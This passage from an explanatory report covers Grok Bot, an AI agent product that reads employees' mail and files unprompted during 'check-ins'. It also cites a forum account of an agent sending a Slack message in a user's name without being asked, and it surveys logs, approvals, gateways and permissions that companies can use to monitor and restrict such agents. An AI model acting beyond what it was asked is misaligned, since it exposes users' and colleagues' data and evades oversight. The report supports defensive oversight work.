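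A hacking case against xAI looks weak. The complaint that xAI didn't properly explain check-ins seems to fit better under US consumer protection law, which forbids companies to deceive their customers. An employer may also have promised its own customers to keep their documents confidential. If a bot reads a document in breach of that promise, the customer can bring a contract claim against the employer, whether or not xAI has broken any law.

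## How can a company see and limit what such an agent does?

A company whose staff use Grok Bot can look for unprompted reads in several places, but most of them would not have shown the requests that NewCore found. It can also limit a bot, by anything from an instruction in the chat to withdrawing the bot's access. Some of the most useful limits are free, which is easy to overlook because much of the advice comes from firms that sell gateways.

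### Where would an unprompted read show up?

| Where to look | Does it record reads? | Does it separate the bot from the user? | Who can consult it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot's chat | Not those made during check-ins | Yes | The user |
| The bot's own answer | Only if its history includes them | Yes | Anyone who can message the bot |
| Usage page in the Cursor dashboard | No, only how much the product was used | Yes, by product | Administrators |
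| Cursor's audit log | No, but it records when someone connects an app | Yes, for events it links to a bot | Administrators on the Enterprise plan |
| Cursor's Action Recording | Yes, without the search terms or the content | Yes | Administrators on the Enterprise plan, through an export |
| Logs of Google Workspace, Slack, Notion and GitHub | Depends on the service and the plan | Sometimes, by the name of the connected app | Administrators of each service |
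| An agent gateway | Yes, if the request passes through it | Yes | Whoever runs the gateway |

An administrator could easily make the mistake of relying on Cursor's audit log to see what a Grok Bot does. The log covers sign-ins, settings, routines and newly connected apps, but according to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, it leaves out the bot's actions. If an employee connected Gmail on 3 November and a bot searched it on 10 November, the log would show the connection but not the search.

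According to xAI's *Grok Bot security*, the search would appear in Action Recording, a separate setting that is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, Cursor stores a record of each tool call and its outcome for 90 days. The record omits the inputs, so a company could learn that a bot had searched Gmail at 4:00 a.m. but not what it had searched for. This protects employees' privacy but also makes it harder to tell a follow-up on one contract from a search of the whole mailbox.

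To read these records, the company has to export them to its own monitoring system. Cursor says the export can group actions by turn, which would make check-ins much easier to identify. A turn with three lookups, no message from the user and no routine is probably a check-in. xAI's description of Action Recording doesn't mention check-ins, but it says the setting covers every tool call, so it should include calls made during check-ins.

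Enterprise customers can also try inference hooks, a beta feature that sends each request for the model to a security server the company chooses. The server allows or refuses the request before the model runs. If the hooks cover check-ins, a company could read the prompt that starts them, which xAI hasn't published. The hooks check only what goes into the model, so a Gmail search could still run. The server could only stop the results from reaching the model, by refusing the next request.

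The connected services keep their own logs, but the bot generally acts under the employee's name. xAI presents this as an advantage because every action can be traced to a named person, but it makes it harder to tell whether that person or their bot opened a file. An OAuth token is tied to a particular app as well as a particular account, so a service can record the app's name, though not every log will show it. When a bot uses the browser instead, the network address may help identify it, because bots' computers share a fixed set of addresses by default. Cursor gives customers the list on request.

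The administrator can quickly test whether each log covers reads instead of assuming it does. The test is to ask a bot to open one harmless document at a known time and then look for that event in each log.

When an agent acts under an employee's name, it also affects colleagues. In a Cursor forum post, *Prevent Cursor's ability to act as me and DM co-workers*, a user describes a Cursor cloud agent that sent a colleague a private Slack message in the user's name without being asked. The message got a useful answer, but the user hadn't expected it and wanted a setting to prevent it. This is one person's account of a write request by a different product, but Grok Bot also uses its owner's identity in Slack.

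### From an instruction in the chat to revoking the token

An instruction in the chat is the weakest limit. It is easy to give, but it can work only if the model receives it in the later turn and follows it. Cursor recommends approvals and Auto Review rules "rather than memory alone". xAI's *Message and collaborate* tells users to send "Stop now" when work should end immediately, which helps only if the user knows the bot is working. Administrators can also write Team Rules, which members can't turn off. These rules reach more people than one user's instruction, but they are still guidance that the model may not follow.

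Auto Review rules are stronger because they apply just before an action, but a model still has to recognise that the action matches a rule. A rule about reading email would also interrupt searches the user had just asked for. An exception for those searches would leave more to the model's judgement. Only an Enterprise administrator can stop users from turning Auto Review off, and the setting that does this is off by default.

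If the proactive messages switch works as described, it stops check-ins before any model runs, which makes it the most direct answer to NewCore's finding. It doesn't limit what a bot reads during a routine or a requested task, so a bot looking for one invoice can still search the whole mailbox.

Narrower permissions apply no matter what starts the bot's turn. Administrators on every plan can block connectors the company doesn't need. Read-only access doesn't prevent unwanted reads. Blocking the Gmail connector leaves Gmail's website open, as xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* explains. If the employee has signed in on the bot's computer, the bot can read the same mail in the browser. Blocking the website requires network controls, which are available only on the Enterprise plan.

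A company can narrow access further by giving the bot a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. Many services let a company limit such an account to the files or calendars that a job needs. SpaceXSI recommends service accounts where the service supports them. For work that needs its own credentials, xAI also advises a separate Cursor user. A second bot under the same user would share the first one's access. A separate account also distinguishes the bot's searches from an employee's in the logs.

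A gateway can also refuse a request that the account's permissions would allow. But the company still has to block xAI's direct connectors and deal with the browser, since both bypass the gateway. Once somebody approves a mail search, the gateway can't control what the bot does with the results.

Revoking the token in Gmail or Slack is the surest way to end a connector's access to that service, but it doesn't delete what the bot has already copied or sign the bot's browser out of the website. xAI says shutting down the bot's cloud computer stops current work but doesn't remove access, and the next session starts a new computer. To shut out a former employee, the company has to revoke the tokens, remove the person from the team, and end their sessions with its sign-in provider.

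### One calendar, on weekdays only

Suppose an administrator wants a bot to read the calendar for a shared meeting room every weekday morning, and nothing else. Connecting an employee's own Google account would give the bot every calendar that employee can see. The administrator could instead proceed as follows:

1. Create a Google account for the bot, turn off its mail and file storage, and share only the meeting-room calendar with it, with permission to view events.
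2. Create a separate Cursor user and connect Google Calendar to it with the new account. Connect no other apps, and turn off the tools that change events.
3. Set up one routine for weekdays at 8 a.m., and turn off proactive messages.
4. Put an invented event on a different calendar and ask the bot to find it. If it succeeds, the permissions are too broad.

The first two steps limit what the bot can read, and they hold even if the model ignores its instructions. The weekday limit is weaker because it only sets when the bot normally reads data. The token also works on Saturday, so a message to the bot that day could lead to another read. And if an office in Tokyo left the bot on California time, Friday's routine would run on Saturday morning in Tokyo.

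To enforce a firm weekday limit, the administrator could run a small script that stops sharing the calendar on Friday evening and shares it again on Monday. A gateway with different rules for different days could do the same. Neither would erase what the bot had read on Friday, which might include next week's meetings. This extra work is probably not worth it for a meeting room.

An Enterprise administrator could also restrict the bot's network access. By default, the list of allowed destinations applies only to the bot's computer, so the administrator has to turn on "Apply to MCP servers" to cover remote connectors too. The calendar and Google Drive connectors share one Google address, but Drive also needs the address for Google Sheets. If the administrator allows the shared address but not the Sheets address, the calendar connector works and Grok Bot blocks the Drive connector.

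Sharing the finished bot with colleagues could undo some of these limits. According to xAI, a shared bot can use a colleague's connected accounts in that colleague's own chat, after asking. A bot that could read only one calendar might then gain access to a colleague's mailbox.

### What the limits cost

Approval works best when requests are rare. McAteer's support bot runs 96 checks a day. If each check needed one approval, a person working eight hours could answer 32, and the other 64 would expire under a three-minute limit like the one on NewCore's gateway.

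Those 32 requests would also look almost identical. After a week of harmless ones, most people would probably press "Allow" without reading, and could easily approve a bad request. "Always allow" avoids the tedium but removes most of the checking. xAI sensibly advises members to prefer "Allow once" for anything that touches accounts, money or shared resources, though this means they have more cards to answer.

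A company would do better to decide in advance which reads need approval. It could let a bot read the meeting-room calendar freely and require approval for every mail search. It can't easily allow the reads that someone asked for and hold the rest, because a gateway has no reliable information about what started the turn. It could use the time of day as a rough guide, but that would also hold up routines that people had scheduled for the night.

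Waiting for approval also makes the product less useful. SpaceXAI's launch post promised that "jobs do not stall when you step away", but a gateway that waits for approval stalls them whenever the user is away. The delay matters little for a morning briefing, because the user can approve the reads on arrival and wait a few minutes. But a bot that is supposed to notice an outage at 3 a.m. can't do so if its reads wait for approval until morning.

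A gateway also brings in another company that handles the traffic. To pass on an approved mail search, it carries the request to Google and returns the results, and it may hold tokens for hundreds of employees, which makes it an attractive target. Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a compromised AI gateway that communicated with cryptomining infrastructure. That gateway connected to Amazon's service for running AI models, not to office apps, and Darktrace sells security products. Still, a break-in at a gateway for mail and calendars could expose far more data than one bot's mistakes.

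Leaving such a vendor could also be difficult. NewCore wants one system to manage a company's staff and its agents, according to The Next Web's *NewCore raises $66m to give AI agents a corporate identity*. Adopting that system would be a much bigger commitment than putting a filter in front of Gmail. NewCore's competitors include Google, whose product Verma and Katkade (2026) describe in *Introducing Agent Gateway ISV ecosystem for security and governance*. OneCLI, which Y Combinator lists, is an open-source gateway with separate access controls for each agent and full audit logs. A company that runs such a gateway itself avoids sharing its traffic with another vendor, but its staff have to maintain it, secure it and check that it works with Grok Bot, whose connectors run on Cursor's servers.

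Most companies should start with the measures that don't require buying anything. An administrator can turn off proactive messages, block unnecessary connectors and revoke old tokens in an afternoon. Employees can turn off individual tools and add their own Auto Review rules. A separate account for the bot may need an extra licence, but that will usually cost less than a gateway.

Free measures are much better at limiting a bot than at showing what it has done. xAI offers the audit log, Action Recording and inference hooks only on the Enterprise plan, so a smaller company on the Teams plan gets no record from Cursor of unprompted reads. It has to rely on the connected services' logs or run a gateway.
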